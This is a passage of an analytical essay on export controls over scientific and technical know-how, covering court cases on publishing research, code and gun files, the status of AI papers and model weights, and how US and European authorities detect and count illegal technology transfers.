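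The minister replied that the team had set out to make the virus airborne, which was a practical goal. She added that *Science* would not have taken a paper with nothing new in it. Almost every publishable paper contains something not yet public, so on this reasoning the public-domain exemption can't cover a new manuscript until it is published. The American rule avoids this problem by treating submission to a journal as publication.

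On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the state. It held that the exemptions must be read narrowly, because the regulation is meant to prevent the spread of weapons and states could not enforce it if each researcher decided for himself whether his work was exempt. The court found that neither exemption applied, because the work had a practical aim and the manuscript contained new information. It also rejected the complaint that the rule put Dutch scientists at a disadvantage, calling it hypothetical, although the London meeting had come close to providing an example.

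Fouchier called the work fundamental in court, but elsewhere he described it as directed at vaccines and at preventing bird flu. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, noted this inconsistency in an interview with The Trench, and it makes Fouchier's case weaker. Scientists applying for grants have good reason to stress the uses of their work, and a licensing officer can read those applications when deciding whether the work is fundamental.

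The Amsterdam appeal court set the ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding any of this. Erasmus had applied for and received a licence, so it had no remaining legal interest in the dispute, and the lower court should not have ruled on the substance. The 2013 findings lost their legal force, but the Dutch government still presented the outcome as a vindication, and van der Bruggen thought the old rule still applied in practice. To get a ruling, a scientist would have to refuse to apply for a licence or be denied one, then sue while publication is on hold.

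As far as van der Bruggen knew, neither court had considered a paper published within the Netherlands. In that case no manuscript crosses a border, but foreign readers see the result within minutes. The government also rejected a proposal for a standing committee to advise researchers. The Dutch academy of sciences said this left "the same uncertainty as before", according to Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research*. Bromley and Maletta report that other EU states differ in how they apply the controls to scientific publications.

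### Encryption code as speech

Americans who object to needing a licence to publish can invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s two academics used this argument against export controls on encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then treated encryption as a munition, told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code is speech and that the ITAR licensing scheme for encryption was an unlawful prior restraint. After control of encryption exports passed to the Commerce Department, she reached the same conclusion about that department's rules,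 the EAR.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. It held that the EAR's licensing rules, as applied to encryption source code, were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials unbounded discretion and applicants no adequate safeguards, such as prompt review by a court. The majority stressed that it was not holding all software to be expressive, and it did not rule on compiled object code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, so the opinion has no force as precedent, though people often cite it as settled law. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the trial judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat.

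The ruling in Peter Junger's case still stands. Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. He lost in the trial court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed the decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

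The court did not strike down the licence requirement. It said that judges should also weigh what code does, and pointed to a middle level of review, under which the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider under the relaxed rules. The current EAR still makes the distinction that Junger disliked. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the regulations, but the electronic version can be.

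### Gun files

A file can also control a machine. In 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told the group to take them down while it decided whether they were ITAR technical data, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The group sued in 2015 and asked the court to let it post the files while the case continued.

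The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, refused in 2016, again by two to one. It held only that the trial judge was entitled to put national defence ahead of the group's interests for the time being, because files could never be recalled once posted. It expressly declined to say whether the group was likely to win its free speech argument. The dissenting judge would have treated the order as a prior restraint.

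No court resolved that argument, because the government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued to stop it, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement's permission to publish. He annulled it in 2019 because the State Department had not followed proper administrative procedure, not because of anything to do with speech. In 2020 the government moved most such files to the Commerce Department's rules. The same judge blocked that transfer for the files, but the Ninth Circuit lifted his order in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

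The Commerce rule makes an exception to the general treatment of published information for some files used to make guns. An electronic file that is ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a gun, or its frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR even after someone posts it. A description of the same gun written for people to read can still count as published, even if it is posted on the same page.

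### An AI paper and a set of weights

Suppose an American AI company writes a paper with every detail of how it trained a model: the data, the settings and the fixes for failed runs. If the authors are free to publish, the EAR don't apply to the draft, even when a co-author in Beijing reads it. Once the paper is online, a Chinese laboratory can follow it without a licence.

The company may publish the model's design but keep the data recipe secret, as many laboratories now do. The recipe is then subject to the EAR, and if officials later add it to the control list, the company could need a licence to share it with a foreign engineer. The control ends if the company publishes the recipe, even a year later. Officials could not easily use classification to prevent publication, because the ordinary classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, which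 usually excludes a private company's research.

A researcher in Rotterdam could need a licence to send the same draft to a foreign journal if the training recipe were on the EU list. Such a recipe serves a practical aim almost by definition, so under the reasoning of the annulled 2013 ruling, the basic-research exemption would be unlikely to cover it.

Weights posted for anyone to download also fit the general American definition of published information, and the 2025 US rule that first added weights to the control list exempted open ones. Weights released only to approved researchers would not qualify, because the public could not get them. Many developers offer a public download under a contract that bans certain uses or sets conditions on sharing the file. BIS has said that copyright does not count as a restriction on dissemination, but the general definition leaves it unclear whether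 such contract terms do.

Regulators chose to make that exemption, and they could use the gun rule as a model for reversing it. BIS could keep weights above some level of capability controlled even when they are posted online. In practice, it could not control copies already abroad, but American companies would have to consider whether they needed a licence before the first release. Such a rule would almost certainly be challenged in court.

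### Are weights speech?

A developer challenging the rule would start from the encryption cases. Weights carry information, researchers study them to learn how models work, and other scientists need them to check published results. In a 2011 case about the sale of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. A licence requirement for posting weights would also be a prior restraint like the one that troubled the judges in Bernstein's case, because officials would decide in advance who may publish.

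The government would argue that weights are a working tool. Junger won because programmers read source code, but people don't read model weights to learn their author's ideas. An automated process produces weights and a machine runs them, so they look more like the object code that the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling, or like a file ready for 3D-printing a gun. The government could also win while accepting that weights are partly speech. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York held that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

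The tool argument seems the stronger of the two for weights. An object does not become speech because researchers study it, or a virus sample would be speech too. But even if a court accepted that the state may regulate weights for what they do, it could still ask whether this licence system gives officials too much discretion, and whether it restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones.

The paper has a much better claim to protection, because a written account of a training method is ordinary scientific speech. A government that wanted to stop it would have to justify restraining the ideas themselves. That is very hard, but in 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He relied on atomic energy law, not export law, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

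As of late 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. The closest rulings concern model output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's death said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A ruling on output would not settle the status of weights, because a court could protect what a printing press prints and still allow export controls on presses.

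## How do illegal transfers come to light?

Customs officers can open a crate, check it against its paperwork and hold it while someone calls the licensing office, but they can't do this with an email. The owner of an emailed drawing also still has the original, so nothing is missing to alert them, as there might be if a machine were stolen. If an engineer explains the drawing to a foreign customer in person, the only evidence may be their memories of the conversation.

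Border officers have little chance of detecting an illegal transfer of know-how, even when it is carried on a physical object. *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019), a SIPRI study, describes a traveller with controlled technology on a flash drive. An officer would have to pick her out, look through the drive and realise that its contents are controlled. Bauer and Bromley consider this extremely unlikely to succeed without intelligence about the traveller or a planned operation with a specialist who can judge the files. To detect transfers by email or phone, the state would have to intercept communications, and EU countries differ enormously in their legal powers and technical skill to do so.

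Bauer and Bromley recommend auditing companies instead. An auditor can examine years of transfers by going through emails, download logs, help-desk reports and invoices, while a border officer sees only one consignment. But auditors need to know which companies to visit, and in 2019 few countries had auditors who specialised in export control. In one Spanish case, the authorities began investigating a firm that sold valves to Iran after noticing that it was applying for fewer export licences. Authorities can only notice such a drop if the firm has applied for licences before.

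Governments see few transfers of know-how directly, so they usually rely on someone else to notice an illegal one first. Most often, this is the company that made the transfer.

### Companies that report themselves

A company that finds it has broken the rules can report itself to the authority, which usually lowers the penalty in return. One such voluntary self-disclosure led to a rare published penalty for a deemed export.

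In January 2007 Intevac, a company in Santa Clara, California, gave a Russian engineer at its headquarters a login to a server holding drawings and blueprints for a product used in making hard disk drives. He could view and print them, which legally counted as an export to Russia. Intevac applied for a licence that June but failed to cut off his access, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc* lists three more releases before the licence was granted in September. In May 2010 an employee of Intevac's Chinese subsidiary used a company login to open a file of similar drawings on a server in Santa Clara. Intevac settled for $115,000 in February 2014, seven years after the first release, without admitting or denying the charges.

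The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) treated the three later releases as an aggravating factor because the company knew by then that it needed a licence. Yet the Bureau had approved the same technology for the same engineer within weeks of the last release, so the three releases probably did little harm. Nobody outside the company was likely to notice them, because the engineer was reading his employer's files on its premises.

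Boeing's violations were similar but far more serious. The company kept technical documents in a digital library that staff around the world could reach. Between 2013 and 2017, three Chinese employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded files under arms export controls from it 25 times. The files included material on the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and two air-launched missiles. Staff and contractors in 18 other countries made 80 more unauthorised downloads.

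Boeing reported all this itself, in some of the 24 disclosures it sent to the State Department between December 2017 and September 2022. The US State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* lists 199 violations, including 127 transfers to Boeing's own foreign employees and contractors. The government concluded that some of the exports to China had harmed national security. In February 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million, and Malay Mail (2024) reported that the department would suspend $24 million of it.

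Boeing is a very large defence contractor and was cooperating with the authorities, but the library's records still had gaps. Boeing could not establish how many people had made the 80 downloads, and for one file it could not even determine the country. The State Department had to estimate the number of some violations, partly because several of the disclosures were only summaries.

One of Boeing's disclosures concerned a training course in Washington state. Its subsidiary Insitu had permission to train Lebanese military pilots on a drone, on condition that nobody discussed a particular data link. A manager emailed this restriction to the person who registered the trainees, but that person overlooked the message, and five pilots learned about the data link. What people say in a classroom is normally very hard to check afterwards, but the company could compare this course with a written licence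 that specified what the instructors had to leave out.

Later in 2024, the defence company RTX, formerly Raytheon Technologies, accepted a $200 million penalty, the largest the US State Department had ever imposed in a standalone export case. The settlement covered 750 violations, and the department suspended half of the penalty on condition that RTX spend that money on compliance (*U.S. Department of State Concludes $200 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations*, 2024). RTX had voluntarily disclosed all 750 violations in 113 separate reports.

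Many of them began with a classification mistake. Staff at Rockwell Collins, an aerospace firm that joined the group in 2018, misunderstood which items the arms rules (the ITAR) covered. They sent controlled data to Chinese firms that made circuit boards for American military aircraft, including Air Force One. In other cases, employees thought their drawings were EAR99, the category that rarely needs a licence, and sent them to four Chinese organisations to get price quotes.

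Self-disclosure works poorly for misclassification, the most common kind of error, because a company can't report a transfer until it realises that the information was controlled. A company that misclassifies a drawing also has little reason to record who receives it. Radical Compliance's *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess* (2024) quotes the State Department's view that the missing records had "potentially" led to further violations that RTX never disclosed.

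### Laptops abroad

Several of RTX's disclosures concerned employees who took work laptops on personal trips. The company's systems can detect roughly where a laptop is connecting from, so an automatic alert can reveal such a trip within minutes. In March 2019, RTX received an alert that an employee was trying to use his laptop in Iran, and it froze access to the hard drive, which held data on the B-2 bomber and the F-22.

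Another RTX employee took a laptop holding 152 controlled files to St Petersburg in 2021. According to Export Compliance Daily's *RTX Gets Record $200M Penalty for Unauthorized Exports, Misclassifications* (2024), the security team received an alert but dismissed it as an error, because a new monitoring tool had been producing false alarms about location. Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations* (2024) says the employee reported the alerts to the team himself. In both accounts, the team ignored the warning. The employee kept his access for another nine days. RTX later found that he had visited his fiancée in Russia four times before and had taken the laptop at least once.

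A third employee went to Lebanon twice with missile data on his laptop. He had asked to take the laptop abroad but left Lebanon off the form. After the first trip he amended the form to say he had been rerouted to "Luban", and the official who checked it did not recognise this as a version of the Arabic name for Lebanon. The US government later concluded that the export had harmed national security and a Pentagon weapons programme.

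Wei Sun, an engineer who had worked at Raytheon for ten years, made himself easier to catch by the way he took a company laptop abroad. *Raytheon Employee Illegally Exported Missile Guidance Technology and Data to China*, a case study on a trade-compliance website, reports that he asked for permission and that Raytheon refused because he worked on an arms-controlled project. According to the case study, he used the laptop outside the United States anyway in January 2019 and emailed his resignation. He returned to the country, pleaded guilty and in November 2020 was sentenced to 38 months in prison.

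These four employees already had the files on machines they were allowed to use at home, so none of them needed to take a file out of the company secretly. An alert shows only that a laptop is in the wrong country, not whether anyone there read the files. The State Department therefore charges the export itself and does not have to prove that a foreign government learned anything.

### Why companies come forward

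Leniency gives companies a good reason to report. According to the law firm Troutman, BIS officials have repeatedly stressed that self-disclosures rarely end in fines, and the exceptions tend to involve high-priority national security matters. In one such case, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 in 2024 for shipping wafers worth about $17 million to a Chinese company under special restrictions. If most disclosures end without a fine, the published cases are probably a small and unusually serious sample of what companies report.

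Large defence contractors have further reasons to disclose violations. They depend on government customers, they expect audits, and a State Department ban on defence exports could cost them far more than a fine. The department decided against such a ban for RTX partly because the company had disclosed its violations. A small firm with one foreign customer may see less to gain from disclosing a violation that nobody else knows about.

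Self-disclosure also does little to catch people who break the rules on purpose. Bauer and Bromley observe that promoting a "culture of compliance" has almost no effect on them. An employee who intends to sell his company's drawings will not tell the compliance office, so the company has to catch him before it can report anything.

### Roth's briefcase

Colleagues sometimes know about illegal transfers that an auditor would miss. The case against John Reece Roth, the best-known academic case in the United States, depended heavily on people around him.

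Roth was an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. In 2005 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company that Roth part-owned, to study plasma actuators for military drones. These devices use ionised gas to steer the air flowing over a wing. Roth took a subcontract of $73,000 a year, which stated that export controls applied.

Roth insisted on employing Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student. Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's who had co-founded the company, worried about leaks, so he tried to have Xin do the basic research and an American student do the sensitive part. This arrangement did not last, and the two students began to share their results with Roth's and Sherman's support.

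University officials warned Roth several times not to take project files to China or discuss the work there. He went on a lecture tour in May 2006. When he landed in Detroit on his way home, customs agents met him and copied the papers in his luggage. They found one of Xin's reports and an agenda showing that Roth had lectured on the project in China, according to Scott and colleagues. The FBI then seized his computer and a thumb drive from his house. Investigators also found a draft paper that Xin had sent him during the trip through a Chinese professor's email.

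The university reported Roth to the government and avoided prosecution. Sherman pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, gave prosecutors his emails and journal entries, and received a 14-month sentence. In July 2009, a judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison, which he entered in January 2012 after losing his appeal.

Border officers found evidence in this case, but they were there to meet Roth, whose employer had already warned him. Bauer and Bromley's traveller with the flash drive would have to attract similar attention beforehand to be caught this way. Roth was also returning from China, so the agents could show that the papers had been there, but it was too late to stop him from taking them.

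### A limousine service

A tip can help investigators discover that someone shared controlled information in conversation. In her 2000 speech, DeBusk, the former head of US export enforcement, described a tip that a visitor from "a country of concern" had been to a sensitive facility. He had not mentioned the facility in his visa application, and he had never gone to the fairly harmless business he listed. He turned out to be closely associated with a programme to build weapons of mass destruction. An agent then established that people at the facility had discussed controlled information with him. DeBusk was still investigating who was responsible when she gave the speech.

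Her office also reviewed visa applications to try to stop such conversations before they took place. Three people connected with a foreign missile programme had obtained visas to visit a limousine service but planned to tour several sensitive American companies. The State Department revoked their visas on the day of their flight, after they had reached the airport.

In both cases, the travel attracted attention. A visa application states where someone plans to go and why, and investigators can compare that with what the person does. If the same people had talked by phone instead, investigators would have had much less evidence.

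### Subpoenas and listed buyers

Sometimes the government discovers a violation before the company reports it. The 3D-printing company 3D Systems owned a business called Quickparts, which made parts to order from customers' designs. Employees emailed controlled designs, including drawings for military electronics and spacecraft, to a subsidiary's office in Guangzhou. The company also kept a mirrored email server in Germany, so a controlled drawing emailed between two Americans could end up there too, and the company had no licence for that export.

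According to the company's annual reports, the case began in October 2017, when BIS subpoenaed documents from it. While collecting them, its staff found other possible violations, which the company began disclosing to the Commerce and State Departments in June 2018. The case is therefore partly a self-disclosure, although the company started looking only because of the subpoena. What first drew BIS to Quickparts is unclear.

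In February 2023 the company settled with both departments. It paid BIS $2.78 million over 19 violations (summarised by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg) and agreed to a $20 million penalty from the State Department. The BIS violations included poor record-keeping and unlicensed exports of metal powder, so the company had mishandled goods as well as drawings.

In the case of Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company whose software and hardware engineers use to design chips, investigators had a name to look for. In February 2015 BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Cadence kept supplying the university through a customer called Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university. That May, Cadence's head of sales in China emailed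 colleagues to tell them to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) subpoenaed Cadence in 2021, about six years after the university's listing. In July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in total. BIS's share was $95 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, which describes the exports as critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons.

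An investigator following up a listed buyer can search a company's sales records for the buyer's name, address and known aliases, without having to judge whether a drawing meets a technical threshold. This works well for design tools because the seller installs hardware, issues software licences and answers support requests, all of which create records. It would work less well for pure know-how. If a Cadence engineer had advised the university for free, there would have been no sale in the company's records.

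Export cases can also start from investigations of other crimes, or run alongside them. According to Bureau of Industry and Security records, a court sentenced Yuksel Senbol to 15 months in October 2024 for passing data related to US Air Force technology to a foreign national. Of the 24 counts listed, 18 concerned fraud or money laundering. Investigators who follow payments on a defence contract may find drawings that export enforcement officials were not looking for.

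### An accident at Georgia Tech

In 2009 an instructor at the Georgia Institute of Technology was preparing to retire. He taught a restricted course on infrared technology, which ships, aircraft and tanks use to aim weapons, and had the course recorded for his successor. The university's media staff had trouble copying the recording to a DVD and offered to put it online instead. He agreed, thinking that only people inside the university could open it.

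The recording and slides went onto a public server on 19 November. The instructor noticed the mistake on 4 December, and staff took the files down at once. By then, people in 36 countries had opened them 676 times. All 16 views of the recording came from the United States, but the slides, 14 of which contained controlled data, had reached users in China, Pakistan and Iran.

A server log can give an exact count without identifying anyone. The university traced most of the internet addresses in the Americas, western Europe and Australia, but not those in the countries of greatest concern. In China and Iran, large blocks of addresses tend to be registered to the government rather than to particular users.

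Georgia Tech waited six months before telling the State Department. In its report, the university said that an Army official considered many of the slides cleared for release, but the Army's Night Vision Lab denied saying this, and Georgia Tech withdrew the claim three months later. In September 2010 the department found serious violations. Scott and colleagues mention extra training and tighter rules on recording courses, but no fine.

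The instructor found the error because he knew the material and happened to check. A stranger who came across the slides would probably not have realised they were restricted, since nothing in the file names indicated it.

### Europe and Taiwan

In December 2019, Bauer and Bromley found no case in which an EU member state had prosecuted an intangible transfer. A clear example of such a prosecution came in July 2025, when a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for breaking EU sanctions on Russia. He had worked for ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and had sent technical files from ASML and the chipmaker NXP to a contact in Russia.

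He admitted copying the files and sending them through Signal, but maintained that he had not needed permission. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, but anyone who seizes an unlocked phone can still read the messages on it. Because he had sent files and not just given advice, the court could examine exactly what he had passed on.

The Taiwanese case involves the world's largest contract chipmaker, TSMC, and its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. In August 2025 prosecutors indicted three former TSMC employees, one of whom had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. According to the prosecutors, he asked former colleagues for details of the process so that his new employer could win more of TSMC's business, and he photographed what they showed him. The prosecutors asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years, and in December they also charged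 Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the offence.

TSMC discovered the leak through its own routine monitoring. Photographing a screen leaves no download record, but someone has to open the document first, which the company's system can log. Google's investigation of its engineer Linwei Ding also started from activity involving company files.

The Taiwanese prosecutors relied on laws protecting trade secrets and national core technologies, not on export controls. Those laws fit the case because the alleged recipient worked for a company from a friendly country and much of the exchange took place within Taiwan. The prosecutors had to show that the defendants took the information without permission, but not that it had crossed a border. TSMC also had a commercial reason to look for leaks, whereas a company that chooses to give drawings to a supplier may see nothing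 wrong with doing so.

In Norway, journalists exposed a case that neither the exporter nor the authorities had raised. The Institute for Energy Technology ran a research reactor at Halden and tested nuclear fuel for foreign clients. The Norwegian press reported that it had supplied results for Brazil's nuclear submarine programme without an export licence. Police became involved, and investigators also found unlicensed work for clients in Russia, Argentina, France and the United States. The institute's management admitted it had not applied for licences and expressed regret.

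Only data had gone from Norway to Brazil, not fuel. The institute's clients had signed declarations about how they would use the results, but its research director said in 2013 that he did not know whether they had kept to them. He probably could not have found out, which is one reason governments want to review such work before it starts.

In 2015, Norway instead expelled a Chinese researcher, Hu Xiaoxiang, on national security grounds. Hu had worked on hypersonic vehicles under Hamid Reza Karimi, an Iranian-German professor. A government can expel a researcher because it fears what he will take home, without proving in criminal court that he has already passed on controlled information. This makes expulsion useful when a transfer would leave no evidence. It also makes mistakes more likely, because the researcher may lose his position without anyone showing that he did something wrong.

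### Students on a register

Teaching usually leaves a list of who attended. A UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea used such lists to examine a space science centre in India that trained students from across Asia. The centre had admitted 30 North Koreans between 1996 and 2016, and several had ties to weapons programmes under sanctions.

One of them, Paek Chang-Ho, took a course in satellite communications in 1999 and 2000. He later became a senior official in North Korea's space agency, and the UN sanctioned him for his part in a rocket launch in December 2012. The panel raised its concerns about the centre in 2016, about 16 years after his course. His attendance did not violate UN sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes, which did not yet exist when he enrolled, but his case shows that the importance of training can take years to become clear.

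The panel could reconstruct who had attended and what the syllabus covered, and judged that parts of the course might help a missile programme, but it could not measure what any student had learned or whether he used it. Scott and colleagues suggest that the centre's staff may not have understood that teaching could contribute to a weapons programme. If so, they would not have thought to report it.

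### The transfer that leaves no trace

In nearly all of these cases, investigators had a document trail or an insider who talked, and often both. This is partly because a transfer without records or witnesses would not come to light. The known cases therefore can't show how common such transfers are.

Advice given from memory would be the hardest kind of transfer to detect. Suppose an engineer has spent five years improving a manufacturing process, with permission to see everything about it. She resigns, takes nothing with her and joins a competitor abroad. When her new colleagues describe three ways of fixing a fault, she tells them that the first two will fail, which saves them perhaps a year of work.

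If an employee moves to a competitor and advises it using what she learned in her old job, her old employer's logs would show only that she had done her job. The competitor would not pay her separately for the advice, because her salary covers it. Her former colleagues might suspect this, but they would not have heard her give the advice. Even the competitor's later success would prove little, because its own engineers might have found the answer themselves.

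Anyone who checked could see that the engineer had gone abroad and taken a new job, and an investigator might become suspicious, as DeBusk's agents did about the visitor with the misleading visa application. But those agents could question the visitor's American hosts. Everyone who heard the engineer's advice works abroad for the competitor and has little reason to talk.

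## How many illegal transfers are caught?

Official counts of illegal technology transfers are small. The fullest public count covers deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. Over six years, the Commerce Department fined 14 companies for making such releases without a licence. Nobody knows how many violations took place, so those 14 may have been most of the violators or a tiny share of them.

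### What American auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the Commerce Department approved 822 applications for deemed-export licences in fiscal 2001, the year to September 2001, and rejected three. These made up almost 10 per cent of all the licences it approved. The share was higher for China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 777 licences for China in fiscal 2002, and 40 per cent of them were for deemed exports.

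Commerce also screened visa applications from people abroad, looking for anyone who might learn controlled technology in the United States without a licence. This gave its field offices 160 leads in fiscal 2001. Commerce had no system for tracking the leads, so it could not readily say how they ended, and some may have involved legal jobs rather than violations.

Officials hardly ever refused a licence, but they attached security conditions to almost every one. A condition might bar a foreign engineer from helping to design computers above a stated performance, or from using a powerful computer unsupervised. Breaking a condition is a violation too, but Commerce staff did not regularly visit firms to check. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) warned that a company could therefore keep receiving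 licences whether or not it had complied with earlier ones. Commerce set up a monitoring programme in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), although many of its licences still included a statement that it "will monitor" holders.

The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, counted about 846 deemed-export applications among the 12,446 that BIS processed in fiscal 2003. He was also concerned that, because of exemptions, nobody had to apply for many foreign students, researchers and green card holders. Releasing technology to them under an exemption is legal, so even perfect enforcement would not add these releases to the count of violations.

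His inspectors also looked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency within the Commerce Department. One of its Maryland laboratories had a controlled five-axis machine tool. Such tools have many civilian uses but can also make missile parts and centrifuges for enriching uranium. The laboratory had about 45 foreign guest researchers at a time, and it was unclear which of them could use the machine or read its manual. The institute was also unsure what other controlled equipment it had. The inspectors reported no illegal release there, but the institute would have had trouble noticing one.

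Officials disagreed about what counted as a violation. The regulations defined the "use" of an item by listing six activities, from operation to refurbishing, joined by "and". Some senior licensing officials held that information was controlled "use" technology only if it covered all six. On that reading, a university could teach a foreign student to operate a controlled machine without a licence. The inspector general objected that hardly anyone does all six jobs, and wanted the "and" changed. After companies and universities raised concerns, Commerce confirmed in May 2006 that the information had to cover all six activities, so this kind of teaching remained legal without a licence.

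The National Institutes of Health, the main US agency for medical research, applied for 37 deemed-export licences between August 2008 and December 2009 on Commerce's advice. Commerce approved 28 and returned nine without a decision. It then told the agency that its work was exempt as fundamental research and that it did not need to apply again. The licence totals therefore include some licences that nobody needed, and may leave out others that employers should have sought.

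### Fourteen companies and a million visas

GAO found that from fiscal 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies about $2.3 million in total for releasing controlled technology to nationals of 25 countries without a licence. The largest fine was $560,000. Sixteen investigations ended in a penalty, and three of them concerned criminal violations. In the criminal cases, Commerce suspended the export privileges of one company and two individuals for 20 years each.

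GAO compared these penalties with two much larger numbers from the same six years. Commerce licensed releases to 3,178 people from 13 countries of concern, and immigration authorities approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas for nationals of those countries. H-1B visas let American employers hire foreigners for skilled jobs. GAO counted only visas for jobs in engineering, computing, the physical sciences and the life sciences, where workers are most likely to encounter controlled technology.

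GAO points out that the law does not require a licence for every visa holder, so the difference of about a million is not a count of missing licences. A programmer who maintains a payroll system needs no licence, wherever she comes from, and neither does a biologist whose laboratory publishes all its research.

The figures also vary greatly between countries, whose names GAO kept classified. Nationals of one country received about 818,000 of the visas, and Commerce licensed releases to 444 people from there. For another country, the figures were about 149,000 visas and 2,184 people. That is roughly one licensed person for every 1,800 visas in the first case and one for every 70 in the second. Differences in licence requirements, jobs or compliance could explain this, but the totals do not show which mattered most.

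Commerce argued that the overall ratio was about right because 3,200 people are about 0.3 per cent of 1.05 million, and about 0.3 per cent of ordinary exports need a Commerce licence. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two percentages should match, and this seems correct. The share of shipments that need a licence depends on what American companies sell abroad, which has no obvious connection with what foreign engineers learn at work.

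Some of Commerce's other explanations were better. A licence exception already covered some releases to nationals of three of the 13 countries, and companies were doing more of their advanced research abroad. Commerce officials also said that employers protect valuable secrets out of self-interest. But the department's enforcement staff told GAO that many small and medium-sized employers had no mechanisms to protect sensitive technology.

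Visa screening almost stopped while the number of visa holders remained high. Commerce screened about 54,000 applications from abroad in fiscal 2001 but only 150 in fiscal 2009, and the number of leads fell from about 160 to one. Officials said they now started from tips and intelligence instead of searching routinely. They said this led to better investigations but gave GAO no documents to support the claim. Starting from tips may well use agents' time better, but it will miss anyone nobody has reported.

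GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) examined enforcement efforts at universities, which had over two million foreign students and scholars in 2019. BIS enforcement agents made 68 outreach visits to universities from fiscal 2016 to 2020, or about 14 a year nationwide. They use these visits to explain the threats and encourage universities to report anything suspicious. BIS had not identified any risk factors to help agents decide which universities to visit first. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which also investigates export violations, made 186 visits, while the FBI could not provide a figure.

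The figure of two million students and scholars, like that of a million visas, is a poor guide to the number of violations. Officials told GAO that export controls do not cover most university research, and that foreign adversaries mainly target research outside the controls. The public version of the audit gives no count of illegal releases. It also omits GAO's findings on enforcement difficulties, because several agencies considered some of that information sensitive.

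The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since given universities more attention. By the end of fiscal 2023, it had assigned a special agent to each of 29 research institutions, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

### The cases of fiscal 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives 65 criminal convictions and 53 administrative actions. These totals combine technology cases with cases about guns, aircraft parts and electronics, but the report's tables briefly describe nearly every case, so readers can count the technology cases.

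The count below includes cases whose descriptions mention technology or technical data and excludes those that mention only goods or software. Two of the 65 convictions are missing from the table because courts sealed them, which leaves 63.

| Type of case | Cases listed | Mention technology or data | Described as deemed exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal convictions | 63 | 3 | 0 |
| Settlements | 11 | 1 | 0 |
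| Temporary denial orders | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Denial orders after a conviction | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The four technology entries involve only three defendants. Cadence, the chip-design company that supplied a Chinese military university, has two entries, one for its conviction and one for its settlement. Its case fits the category only partly, because it exported hardware and software as well as design technology. The other two defendants are Yuksel Senbol, who passed on data related to US Air Force technology, and Liming Li, who was sentenced to a year and a day for possessing trade secrets. BIS describes Li's case as theft of trade secrets and export of technology to China.

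A looser rule would raise the count from three to four by adding the conviction of Richard Shih, which involved software along with oxygen analysers and imaging equipment for listed Chinese organisations. By comparison, 28 of the 63 convictions concerned guns, gun parts or ammunition.

Most of the administrative actions involved cases that were already known. A temporary denial order bars a company from dealing in American exports for a limited time, and BIS mostly used these orders to renew restrictions on Russian airlines. The 29 denial orders issued after convictions took away the offenders' export privileges. Only the 11 settlements resolved accusations that BIS itself had brought.

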